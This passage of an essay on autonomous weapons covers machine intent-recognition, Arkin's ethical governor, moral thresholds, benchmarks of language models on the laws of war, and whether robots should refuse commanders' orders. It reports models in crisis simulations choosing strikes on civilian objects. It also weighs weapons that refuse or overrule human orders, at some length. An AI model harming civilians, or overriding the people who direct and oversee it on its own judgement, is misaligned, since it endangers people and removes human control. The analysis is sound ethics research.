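Training on examples doesn't remove the problem, though, because someone has to label them. Labellers might watch a video of a boy carrying ammunition to fighters at the front, or of a woman cooking for them. They may know exactly what each person did and still disagree about whether it counts as taking part in the fighting. More footage wouldn't settle that question, and their answer affects who may be killed. If they label the boy a fighter, a model trained on their labels will tend to label similar boys the same way, and its users will see this as a matter of perception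 rather than a moral judgement.

Sharkey is right that telling a fighter from a civilian depends on judgement, but this is equally true for the soldier, who also has to decide about the boy. The robot's case differs from the soldier's in when the decision is made and how widely it applies.

### What current models infer from a scene

Some recent models are good at inferring intentions in ordinary life. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) presents a video model that lists several goals that would explain a person's behaviour, then picks the one that fits best. The model reached up to 80 percent accuracy, which matched human performance. This result is hard to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's unqualified claim that a robot could not understand intentions. But the design assumes that the person isn't being deceptive or trying to do something impossible. That is reasonable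 for a household robot watching someone make coffee, but the people who matter most at a checkpoint are the ones trying to deceive the robot.

Other tests are less encouraging. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave two psychological tests to nine leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one test, the models described silent animations in which, for example, one triangle coaxes or mocks another. Other models then scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. The models averaged 2.31, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study. The models were at a disadvantage because they saw each clip as sixteen still frames in a grid. But a drone high above a village may also have little more to go on than a few moving shapes. If it misses the intention in that movement,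 it will detect the mother only as a figure running toward a soldier.

In the other test, a figure sits across a table from the model, and a screen hides one of the blocks from the figure. When the figure asks for the largest block, the model should choose the largest one the figure can see. The models chose the hidden block on 78 percent of trials. Seven of the nine models got none of the twelve scenes right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got them all. In a version where people had to reach for real objects, adults made the same mistake 24 percent of the time and six-year-olds 52 percent.

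The same failure could kill the driver at the checkpoint. If a parked lorry hides the warning light from him, he isn't ignoring it, but an autonomous gun that doesn't account for what he can see will treat him as if he were. Designers may be able to correct this. When Zhang and colleagues first asked the models what the figure could see, three that had previously got every scene wrong got at least ten of the twelve right, but GPT-5.4 still got none right.

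Smaller models may hardly use the picture. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks where agents had to signal to each other without words and act on the signals. Most failed to produce coherent signals, and the models failed to act on signals even when there were some to read. One model behaved almost the same whatever it saw, and another gave better signals without the images. A system with an explicit structure for tracking other agents' mental states succeeded, so the tasks were possible.

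None of these tests used battlefield footage, and companies have released stronger models since. The results so far suggest that a model that understands scenes in a kitchen may not understand those at a checkpoint, so an army would have to test it on scenes like the ones it will meet, including some where people are pretending.

### The price of holding fire

Supporters of robots reply that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure, because it has no life to lose.

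The robot first has to detect that it is unsure, and skill at recognising things doesn't guarantee this. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) describes a test of five fairly small open models on scenes of battlefield first aid, including questions they should decline to answer. The model that was best at recognising treatments got 85 percent right but scored 26 percent on declining. Another got 74 percent of treatments right and scored 93 percent on declining. If an army chose between these two on recognition alone, it would pick the one less suited to a weapon that is supposed to stop when in doubt.

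Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In the hostage puzzle, suppose the robot may shoot the man in the room of five only if it is at least 95 percent sure that he is a gunman, and p is 0.9. The robot leaves him alone and fires into the other two rooms, so the expected number of deaths is 4.5. Shooting him would have reduced it to 2.1.

That seemingly technical rule implies a value for w, the number of times worse it is to kill an innocent person than to fail to save one. If the robot must be sure to degree t, the rule makes sense in the puzzle only if w = (5t − 2)/(1 − t). The table gives the results, along with two variations in which the robot has a third round and so doesn't have to abandon one of the rooms.

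| Certainty required before shooting | Implied w in the original puzzle | Implied w with a third round | Implied w with a third round and only one hostage in the doubtful room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 90% | 25 | 45 | 9 |
| 95% | 55 | 95 | 19 |
| 99% | 295 | 495 | 99 |

A programmer who picks 95 percent because it sounds careful has therefore taken a position on how much worse killing is than letting die, and that position changes with the number of hostages if the threshold stays fixed. Someone who thought killing was 19 times as bad as letting die would require 95 percent certainty to save one hostage, but only 79 percent to save five.

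One reasonable defence of a fixed percentage is that each person may be entitled not to be shot on weak evidence, however many others would benefit. But that is also a moral view, and people who accept it still have to decide how strong the evidence must be. Under Article 50, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the article doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

The commenter who said that recognising a noncombatant isn't an ethical problem was therefore right about estimating how likely someone is to be a combatant, but not about deciding to treat him as one. "There is a 90 percent chance that he is a gunman" is a factual claim, and good enough tests could show whether a machine's claims of this kind are well calibrated. "He is a gunman" is different if a weapon will fire because of it, since the system's designers have already decided that the remaining doubt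 is acceptable. Engineers can separate the estimate from the decision by having the software report a probability and letting someone else set the threshold. If the software only outputs "combatant" or "civilian", its designers have set the threshold themselves, perhaps without noticing.

Armies already put figures on a related question, how much civilian harm is acceptable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military targeting, takes its thresholds from an American military measure called the Non-combatant Casualty Value. A machine can apply such a figure, but the people who chose it made a moral judgement.

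### A wounded man, raised hands and a rifle

Suppose an explosion has thrown a fighter to the ground, his rifle has landed beside him, and his hand is moving. Whether he is reaching for the rifle or for a bandage is a fact, and so is the extent of his injuries. But knowing every injury wouldn't settle whether the law protects him, because it protects someone who is too badly hurt to defend himself, and that is a matter of degree. A man with a broken leg can still shoot, and even one who is losing consciousness might manage one wild shot. Someone has to decide where protection begins, and then how sure to be that this man has reached that point. The second decision is easy if nobody is in his line of fire, since he isn't going anywhere and waiting carries little risk, but if a medic is crawling toward him, a delay could get the medic killed.

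Suppose an enemy fighter walks toward a squad with his hands up. A machine can recognise the gesture, but the squad needs to know whether he means it. If he is pretending, he will set off a bomb and kill three soldiers. Let f be the chance that he is pretending, and let w be the harm of killing a man who is really surrendering, measured in soldiers' deaths. Sparing him leads to 3f expected deaths, and shooting him leads to an expected harm of w(1 − f), so the two are equal when f = w/(3 + w). With w = 1, the soldiers should shoot only if the chance of a trick is above 25 percent, and with w = 5 only if it is above about 63 percent. Estimating f is a factual question, but choosing w means deciding how much danger soldiers must accept for the sake of an enemy who has probably given up. A robot that goes forward alone to search him can avoid most of that choice, because if he is pretending,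 the bomb will destroy a machine rather than kill soldiers.

The LessWrong commenter did call a variation on this case ethical, one in which a man surrenders and then seems aggressive. But much of the difficulty in that case is factual. The man either lunged at a guard or tripped, and a slow-motion replay might show which. The guard has to choose without a replay, so he must decide how likely a lunge has to be before he may shoot a prisoner.

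A civilian carrying a rifle can be even harder to tell from a fighter. In a district where most farmers own a rifle, carrying one is weak evidence, and it is more useful to know where the man is going and whom he expects to meet. Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, the same trick as with the sixth hostage. A child with an empty rifle is no threat, so an agent that knew the rifle was empty would have no dilemma. Suppose instead that the captors have loaded the rifle, and the child, terrified of them, is about to fire at a patrol. The soldiers may be certain of all this, and the law would generally allow them to shoot, but some would still think it wrong to kill the child if they could take cover instead.

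## How a machine would choose: written rules and trained models

A soldier who sees that child raise the loaded rifle can decide on the spot whether to shoot or take cover. A robot's response depends on choices its designers and commanders made earlier, perhaps months before and far away.

The designers choose a policy, such as "fire if the threat is at least 90 percent certain and nobody can take cover", and what happens to this particular child then depends on the robot's estimates on the day. In the hostage puzzle, the designers would decide how much worse killing is than letting die (w), and the robot would estimate the chance that the man is a gunman (p). The designers would therefore make the difficult moral choice, leaving the robot with much of the difficulty of working out the facts.

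This gives designers an advantage over the soldier, who is frightened and has only a few seconds. They can argue about w for a year, consult lawyers and test the policy on hundreds of invented cases. But a policy can only mention features that someone has thought of. If the child is holding the rifle by the barrel to hand it over, a soldier may understand at once, but the policy may not cover that case. Other people also shaped the soldier's habits, through upbringing and training, but the soldier can set a habit aside when it plainly doesn't fit.

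Engineers can give a robot its policy by writing rules or by training a model on examples. Ronald Arkin's architecture is a detailed attempt at writing rules.

### Arkin's architecture, step by step

Arkin set out the design in a 2007 report. His final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), lists simulated prototypes of three main parts: an ethical governor, an ethical adaptor and a responsibility advisor.

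The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It takes its name from the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, it works roughly like this:

1. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as bombing a group of fighters.
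2. The governor converts sensor data and outside intelligence into yes-or-no statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". If the robot hasn't identified the target with enough certainty, it may not fire, but it can try to get a better look.
3. The governor compares these statements with a list of *prohibitions* taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
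4. It then looks for an *obligation*, a rule of engagement that requires the robot to attack this kind of target. Without one, the robot holds its fire.
5. If the attack passes both tests, the governor searches for the weapon, aim and firing position that would stop the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot doesn't fire.

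The fourth step restrains the robot more than the law restrains a soldier, who may attack an enemy fighter without orders to attack that kind of target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, wanted the robot to attack only when it had a specific obligation to do so, partly because this makes it easier to trace an attack to the person who authorised it.

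In one test scenario, a simulated drone patrols an area where it may attack groups of enemy soldiers inside marked "kill zones". It finds fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside one of these zones. Its control software is set to attack every enemy it identifies, so it proposes a strike. But one prohibition covers any identified target near a cultural landmark, and the software classes the cemetery as one. The governor blocks the strike and reports the reason to the commander. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

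The governor gave the same answer as the real commanders, but the test was easy because the simulation supplied the facts that the men were fighters and the place was a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues admit that, in most situations, the technology of the time could not identify targets accurately enough. The rule is also cruder than the law of war. As written, it would stop the robot from firing at a sniper shooting from behind a gravestone, whereas the law can allow soldiers to fire back.

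A second scenario tests the search for the least harmful attack. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The program tries different firing positions and rejects those that would damage the hospital or the apartments. It selects one that spares both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. A table determines whether that is acceptable by limiting how much civilian harm the robot may cause for targets at each of five levels of military importance. The entries in the prototype's table were hypothetical, and the program could not determine what they should be.

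#### A variable called guilt

After each attack, the robot's ethical adaptor compares the harm the robot caused with the harm it had predicted. If the actual harm is worse by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a number that Arkin's team called "guilt", though they didn't claim that the robot feels anything. As the number rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At 100 it switches off the last of them, and the robot can then only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the restriction.

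In Arkin and colleagues' demonstration, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor adds 1 point for each dead civilian, 50 for underestimating civilian deaths by one level and 25 for underestimating damage to buildings by one level. It multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

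0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75.

The helicopter loses its bombs and has to use missiles on the next target. That attack kills more civilians than predicted, and the adaptor switches everything off.

Only 1.5 of the 57.75 points come from the two deaths, and the rest from the bad predictions. If the robot had predicted all this harm and attacked anyway because the target was important enough, its self-assessment would have added no points. The variable mostly measures how badly the robot misjudged the harm. That is useful for catching a faulty sensor or a bad model of bomb damage, but it is an odd measure of wrongdoing. The weights were arbitrary and only for illustration, but they show how much someone would have to decide. For example, a single death on the robot's own side counts as infinite guilt and disables every weapon at once.

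IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that the system acts only after the robot has done something terrible. That is true, but the system can still prevent the next mistake. A more serious limitation is that the robot has to find out that it made a mistake. In the demonstration, ground troops reported the two deaths to the helicopter. Arkin's team also planned for the robot to review its errors after a mission and add new prohibitions, but they hadn't built that part.

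#### Signing for the rules

Before the mission, the responsibility advisor checks that the operator is authorised and trained, then displays each obligation to use force, with real cases that illustrate its ethical problems. The operator must accept the obligations one at a time, read any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type their name to accept responsibility. The people who write the rules and those who translate them into code are also responsible for their part.

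This makes the advance decision explicit, but clicking through a list doesn't prove that anyone has thought about the decision. Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor by having an experimenter pose as an inexperienced user. The right warnings appeared, including one against attacking fighters in a cemetery. The team left it to later experiments to measure whether operators who saw the warnings made better decisions.

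### The hostage puzzle in Arkin's design

Suppose a robot with this design faces the hostage puzzle. Its written rules require it to stop anyone about to kill a hostage, no prohibition applies, and it must be at least 90 percent certain that a man is a gunman before shooting him.

If p is 0.8, the governor blocks any shot at the man in the room of five, so the robot fires into the rooms of three and two. The 90 percent threshold determines this choice. A person has to set that threshold before the mission, which implies a w of 25.

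If p is 0.95, the governor allows a shot into any of the three rooms. It checks each proposed shot separately and doesn't compare plans for using both rounds, so all three plans pass.

| Rooms the robot fires into | Does the governor allow it at p = 0.95? | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Five and three | Yes | 2.05 |
| Five and two | Yes | 3.05 |
| Three and two | Yes | 4.75 |

The governor can only veto a plan, so some other part of the robot has to find the best one. A designer could give the room of five a higher priority, but then a person would again have supplied the answer, or at least the principle that larger groups come first.

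Converting probabilities to yes-or-no statements also discards information. Once the probability that the man is a gunman passes the threshold, the program treats him as one and leaves out the remaining 5 percent chance that he is a hostage when it counts possible harm to civilians.

In other versions of the puzzle, the robot doesn't fire at all. If the gang is holding the hostages in a mosque, the rule that protected the cemetery blocks every shot, even one that wouldn't damage the building. A soldier would probably see that a rule against damaging mosques wasn't meant to protect gunmen inside one. The robot also doesn't fire if the people who wrote its rules thought only of enemy soldiers and included no obligation that covers a criminal gang. When the robot doesn't fire, the expected number of deaths at p = 0.95 is 9.75.

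The adaptor would eventually stop a robot that kept shooting captives by mistake. With the demonstration's weights, each captive it killed after predicting no civilian deaths would add 51 points before the adjustment for the mission's importance. The robot would lose all its weapons after two such deaths on a mission of low importance, three on one of medium importance, and four on one of high importance. Few people would choose those numbers on purpose, but anyone who set the weights would be choosing how many such deaths it takes to disarm the robot.

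Arkin didn't design the system for hostage rescue. Respondents to his project's online survey thought that armies should avoid using robots for such missions. He explained in The World (2013) that he had in mind specialised missions in "total war" rather than places with many civilians. But his examples included clearing buildings, and soldiers who do this don't always know who is in the next room.

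### What came of the design

Arkin's architecture is now of historical interest. He told the journalist Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the Defense Department after submitting the project. In an interview with Robohub, he described a version for health care, an "intervening ethical governor" that helps manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

His more recent military work is about testing weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a project, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to give autonomous weapons "readiness" scores. Testers simulate many variations of a mission, including the one with the convoy, the hospital and the taxi, and score the weapon against each of five principles for responsible AI. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it barely meets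 the legal standard a military lawyer has defined, and higher numbers mean it does better. Letters record abilities beyond what the law requires, such as reducing civilian harm further or helping with difficult choices.

The letters are meant for cases like the child with the loaded rifle, because shooting a child soldier may be legal even when an alternative exists. Trying many variations is also a sensible way to examine a decision made in advance, since it can reveal that a policy works for one position of the taxi and fails for another. But a simulation contains only the variations its designers know how to generate, and lawyers and engineers still have to decide what counts as a good result.

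### Whether anyone can write morality as rules

A better programmer could fix the rule about mosques, but the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, so a machine that follows such a list can't reproduce it. In *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, Arandjelović distinguishes a strong form of this objection, that no set of rules could work, from a weaker one, that the rules would be too complicated to be practical.

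It's easy to see why people believe at least the weaker form. "Don't shoot a prisoner" needs an exception for a prisoner who has grabbed a gun. That exception needs its own exception if the gun is empty, and perhaps another if the guard can't know that. Each new case seems to need another clause, yet people can judge such cases without memorising a full list of exceptions.

One reply is Bogosian's point that soldiers already follow rules. In 2008, a commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* similarly argued that armies issue rules of engagement instead of telling troops to be ethical. If soldiers can fight acceptably by following rules, perhaps a robot can too.

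This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a robot must work out morality from first principles. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) similarly argue that engineers don't need to build a truly ethical robot, only one that obeys the law of war and its rules of engagement, or that behaves well in the situations where an army will use it. They add that even this may be harder than it looks.

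Rules of engagement are hard to give to a machine because armies write them for people. A rule that soldiers may fire on anyone who shows "hostile intent" is useful because its readers already have some idea of what hostile intent looks like. Even so, Arkin and colleagues cite evidence that poorly worded or poorly explained rules have often contributed to needless deaths among soldiers and to violations of the law. For a robot, a programmer must also translate the rule into code, and there is no human reader to notice if the result is absurd.

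In a 2018 argument that Arandjelović discusses, the philosopher Susanne Burri says a robot doesn't need to handle every moral situation if a conscientious commander uses it only where simple conditions are enough to make killing permissible. For example, a commander might send an autonomous torpedo against warships in waters that civilian ships have left. The commander has then already made the judgement that can't be written into rules. This works well if the waters stay clear of civilian ships, but less well in a town, where the situation can change before the weapon arrives.

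Arandjelović thinks the objection applies a double standard. In his view, people can't write down human morality mainly because human judgements are inconsistent, both within one person and between people, so critics are asking machines to meet a standard that humans don't meet. He also points out that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so human judgement must be mechanical too.

Inconsistency is surely part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it. A perfectly consistent judge might still consider too many things for anyone to list. And even if the brain is a machine, we may not be able to write down what it does as rules that fit in a manual.

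Incomplete rules can still be useful. If they only stop a robot from firing, they are fairly safe where holding fire harms nobody, as with an enemy convoy that the army can attack tomorrow. Much of Arkin's design relies on this. In the hostage puzzle, up to ten people can die if the robot holds fire, so there is no safe default and gaps in the rules matter much more. The codifiability objection is therefore strongest in rescues and in defending other people, where a robot must judge correctly both when to fire and when not to.

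### Trained models and the laws of war

A trained model avoids part of this objection because nobody has to write the rules. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text, including legal judgments and arguments about war, and may respond sensibly to a case that no programmer foresaw. But engineers can't inspect it to find its value of w. Arkin's team decided against this kind of learning for the ethical parts of their robot, and ruled out any learning during a mission. They wanted operators to be able to inspect the rules and know what they were launching.

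Armies have mostly considered language models for planning and advice rather than for aiming weapons, so researchers tend to test them by describing a military situation and asking what to do.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. The researchers removed the names of countries and places. Where they could see a model's internal probabilities, they also discarded scenarios it seemed to have memorised. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario. Many scenarios contain legal traps, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. The researchers measured how often each model recommended a lawful action and, separately, how often it mentioned the legal constraints that applied.

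The best closed models, which run on their owners' servers, mostly complied with the law. Small models designed to run on portable hardware did far worse, with violation rates approaching 70 percent. Models also performed much worse when the researchers compressed them to save memory or removed information from the scenarios. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering reduced violations.

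The 70 percent figure comes from scenarios that researchers chose for their legal difficulty, so it doesn't mean that such a model would break the law in 70 percent of ordinary missions. But the gap between large and small models is a problem for autonomous weapons. Armies want these weapons partly because they can work when the enemy jams their radio links, and a weapon without a link can't use a large model on a distant server. It has to carry its own model, which will probably be small and compressed and may not have time to write out its reasoning.

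*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Drinkall, tested how models behave over the course of a crisis. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played national leaders in 90 simulations set in three regions, choosing actions turn by turn. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. An army that picked one of these models over another would be making a moral choice, even if its buyers did not see it as one.

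The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. The average casualty value of their chosen actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Nobody had retrained the models between turns, so even when a model is fixed in advance, its w can depend on what has happened so far, as a soldier's can after a week of fighting. Testing the models on each question once, in a fresh conversation, would have missed this.

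These models are no longer current, and Drinkall did not adapt them for military work, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a system an army might buy today would behave. The wide differences between models and the drift within a simulation are still good reasons to test each new model over a long crisis.

#### The same question, a different answer

Language models can also be inconsistent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) asked five models for open-ended advice in a military crisis and compared each model's answers with one another. For all five, the answers differed far more than changes in wording or sentence structure would explain. The models were more consistent when they had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses were reasonable.

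The researchers used the models' default setting, which adds randomness to the choice of words. Engineers can turn this randomness down, so some of the inconsistency was avoidable. But even a model that always gives the same answer to the same question may change its answer when someone rephrases it, and two sergeants rarely describe a scene in the same words. An army should test for both kinds of inconsistency.

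None of these results shows how often models agree with human officers. WARBENCH compares models with the law as experts understand it, and Drinkall doesn't claim to have objectively correct answers for his crises. To learn whether a model is worse than the officer it would replace, researchers would have to give both the same scenarios, with the same information and time limit. They couldn't judge the model by agreement alone, because officers disagree with each other and are sometimes wrong. If two officers agree on 70 percent of hard cases, a model that agrees with each of them just as often may be no more eccentric than they are.

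Engineers could combine the two approaches by having a trained model propose actions and a governor like Arkin's veto any that violate its written prohibitions. The model would supply flexibility, and people could still inspect the prohibitions. The governor should block the strike if the model recognises a hospital and recommends bombing it anyway. But if the governor relies on the same model to describe the scene, it wouldn't block a strike on a hospital that the model had mistaken for a barracks.

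### A thousand copies of one mistake

An army can copy a policy into every weapon it owns, whether engineers wrote the policy or trained it. This can leave the expected number of mistakes unchanged but make the worst case far worse, because all the weapons can make the same mistake. The difference is smaller if human guards also tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

Suppose a car approaches each of 1,000 checkpoints, and each car has a 75 percent chance of carrying a bomb. The right policy is to fire only when that chance is above 90 percent, but each guard has a 5 percent chance of using a 60 percent threshold and firing wrongly. If autonomous guns running the same software replace the guards, there is a 5 percent chance that an engineer has entered 60 instead of 90, in which case all 1,000 guns fire.

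The table compares the results. A correlation of 0 means that one guard's mistake doesn't help us predict the next guard's, and 1 means that either all the guards make the mistake or none do. The standard deviation measures how far the total typically is from 50.

| Correlation between mistakes | Expected wrongful shootings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent guards) | 50 | 7 |
| 0.1 (guards with some shared habits) | 50 | 69 |
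| 1 (identical guns facing identical cars) | 50 | 218 |

Even a weak correlation makes the guards' total far less predictable, so people and machines differ less than a comparison with fully independent guards suggests. The bottom row also exaggerates the danger from machines, because real cars differ in how likely they are to carry a bomb, and the wrong threshold only matters when that chance is between 60 and 90 percent. If one checkpoint in fifty meets such a car on a given night, the faulty software causes 20 wrongful shootings instead of 1,000.

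Buying models from several companies might spread the risk, but only to the extent that their flaws differ. All three models in Drinkall's simulations attacked civilian objects.

The army can also limit the damage by updating every gun at once. Suppose that after ten wrongful shootings, investigators discover that the threshold is wrong and the army corrects it immediately. With a 5 percent chance that the flaw exists, the expected number of wrongful shootings falls from 50 to 0.5. Finding one guard who fires too readily does much less to identify the others, because each guard makes the mistake separately.

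How much this helps depends on how quickly the mistakes happen. If the ten shootings are spread over a month, investigators have time to examine the cars and trace the fault. If a rumoured attack sends families onto the roads and all the guns fire on the same night, the correction comes too late. The army also needs a way to send the correction to the guns. A gun that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio may go on using the wrong threshold until someone can update it by cable.

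## Orders from a commander who may be wrong

People can also correct a weapon during a mission by ordering it to stop. This helps if the weapon is making a mistake and the commander isn't. But sometimes the commander is mistaken, a problem soldiers have always faced.

Suppose the agent in the hostage puzzle now knows that the man in the room of five is a gunman. It is about to fire into the rooms of five and three, which would save eight hostages and lose two, when a commander orders it to hold fire. The reason for the order may be a deal that frees all ten hostages if nobody shoots. Let q now stand for the chance that this deal exists and the gang will keep it. Otherwise, all ten die if the agent holds fire. Obeying leads to 10(1 − q) expected deaths and firing leads to 2, so obeying is better only when q is above 0.8.

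This threshold is high because the agent would be risking eight lives it can save in order to save two more. Obeying a commander who is right about such deals three times in four results in 2.5 expected deaths, even though he sounds fairly reliable. If the agent had only one round and could save only the room of five, obeying would be better whenever q was above 0.5.

Disobedience can also do harm outside the building, because commanders can't coordinate an army whose soldiers follow only the orders they agree with. If each act of disobedience led to an average of one extra death elsewhere, the expected deaths from firing would rise to 3 and the threshold would fall to 0.7.

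The right response depends on why the agent doubts the order. If the commander is ill-informed, the agent can tell him what it sees. If the gang has bribed him, telling him is useless and the agent needs to reach someone above him. If a gang member is using a stolen radio, the agent needs to find out who is speaking. The agent can also have more than one of these doubts at once. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that the order is genuine, and genuine orders of this kind are right 90 percent of the time. If no deal lies behind a forged order, q is about 0.86 and the agent should obey. If the agent is only 85 percent sure that the order is genuine, q is about 0.77 and it should fire.

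### What the law asks of a soldier

The law doesn't require soldiers to estimate q. They must obey lawful orders or risk court-martial. Walker-Munro explains in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* (2023) that they may presume an order is lawful if it comes from a superior acting within his professional competence and isn't clearly illegal. If an order is ambiguous, they should ask what it means, and if they can't get an answer, they should follow the law of war.

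Soldiers also have a duty to disobey a *manifestly unlawful* order, one that a person of ordinary understanding would immediately recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Most soldiers aren't lawyers, so the law doesn't require them to notice every subtle breach.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, takes a similar approach. Under the text quoted in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, someone who commits a crime on orders is still responsible unless they were legally obliged to obey, they didn't know the order was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. A gunner who shells a house after his commander calls it an enemy headquarters might therefore have a defence, but not if the commander had told him it was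 an orphanage. Courts have given little guidance on the cases in between. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* notes that when the court first considered this defence, it did so in three pages near the end of an 822-page judgment.

The order to hold fire in the hostage puzzle is not manifestly unlawful. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) points out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but don't oblige them to. A soldier who obeyed would therefore probably be safe from prosecution even if q were 0.3, when the expected number of deaths is 7 if he obeys and 2 if he fires. He would be much less safe if he knew that the commander wanted the hostages dead.

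Countries also disagree about how far the right to refuse extends. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) compares two officers who thought the Iraq war was illegal. Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy with the US Army in 2006. The courts rejected his argument, and he eventually left with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major refused to work on a software project that might have supported the war, and in 2005 a German court acquitted him because the constitution protected his freedom of conscience. An army that wants its robots to refuse orders "as a soldier would" therefore has to choose which country's standard to apply.

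### Rules of engagement for robots

To follow even the narrowest version of the soldier's rule, a robot would have to identify the sender, work out what would happen if it obeyed, and recognise when that would be a crime. The wording of an order often isn't enough to tell. "Clear the building" is an ordinary order if the building is full of enemy troops, but an order for a massacre if it is full of families. The robot therefore needs to understand the scene as well as if it were choosing the target itself.

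Grimal and Pollard propose "robot rules of engagement" for checking orders, which work roughly like this:

1. The system checks that the order is authentic.
2. It checks the order against the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, and repeats these checks as the situation changes.
3. It compares the order with other treaties, the customs of war and the army's own manuals, and looks for signs that the commander is acting out of revenge or fear.
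4. If the order fails a check, the system refuses it. Otherwise the order goes ahead.

In a *passive* refusal, the system reports the problem but lets the commander give a similar order. In an *active* refusal, it rejects the order immediately but will still accept similar ones. In a *preventative* refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

Grimal and Pollard want the system to act like a military lawyer, so it would refuse some orders that many soldiers would have to obey. They argue that soldiers often hesitate to refuse because they fear prison or their comrades' contempt, neither of which would deter a machine. That difference is an advantage if the machine understands the situation. They compare the system to the anti-stall systems that correct pilots' errors, but also mention that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max. A weapon that wrongly refused an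 order would likewise overrule a person who was right.

A robot that can refuse orders could easily refuse more lawful ones than unlawful ones. Suppose one order in a thousand is unlawful, and the robot judges 99 percent of both lawful and unlawful orders correctly. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about ten unlawful ones and a hundred lawful ones. That might be worthwhile if the ten were orders to commit massacres and the hundred were orders to go on routine patrols, but not if many of the hundred were orders to defend a town under attack. An enemy could also trick the robot into refusing lawful orders, for example by playing recordings of children from a bunker so that attacking it seems unlawful.

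The proposed rules wouldn't help much in the hostage puzzle, because they are mainly for detecting unlawful attacks, and the order here is to hold fire. If the order were genuine and the commander showed no improper motive, it would probably pass every check even if q were 0.1. The robot would then obey, which would result in 9 expected deaths, compared with 2 if it fired.

#### Forged orders

A robot can check a digital signature more reliably than a tired soldier can recognise a voice on the radio, especially now that software can imitate voices. But a valid signature shows only that the sender had the right key. Grimal and Pollard suggest that a fighter pilot could satisfy the first check by logging in at the start of a shift. If someone captured a commander's tablet after he had logged in, the captor's orders would pass the check too. A soldier who knows the commander might notice him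 using odd phrases or sounding as if someone is threatening him.

Stricter checks create the opposite risk, that the robot will reject a genuine order because the commander has lost his key or jamming has garbled the message. The robot can usually wait for a clean copy of an order to attack, but if it waits for a clean copy of an order to stop, it may kill the people the commander was trying to save. An army might therefore accept weaker proof for orders to stop than for orders to attack, although an enemy who learned this would try to switch off the army's weapons with forged orders.

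### Whose refusal it is

Some people object to a robot refusing an order even when the robot is right. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, argues that preventing someone from breaking the law is different from enabling them to follow it. If a commander orders a strike on a crowded market and the weapon refuses, the commander hasn't broken the law, but he hasn't chosen to comply with it either. Holland Michel calls the result a "third thing" and thinks that people who rely on such weapons become less able to comply deliberately.

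This is a reasonable worry about habits. A commander who expects the weapon to catch unlawful orders may stop checking them himself, and then nobody notices the ones it misses. But a human gunner who refuses to shell the market also frustrates the commander's intention, and few people would object. The difference is that the gunner is deliberately following the law, while the weapon may only be carrying out its designers' instructions.

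*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that a machine which refuses its user isn't disobeying the developers who built it to refuse. The dispute over the market is therefore partly between the officers who approved the weapon's rules last year and the commander using it today. If the commander knows that the "crowd" is made up of soldiers dressed as shoppers, the officers' rule may be blocking a lawful attack.

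### Asking the commander to reconsider

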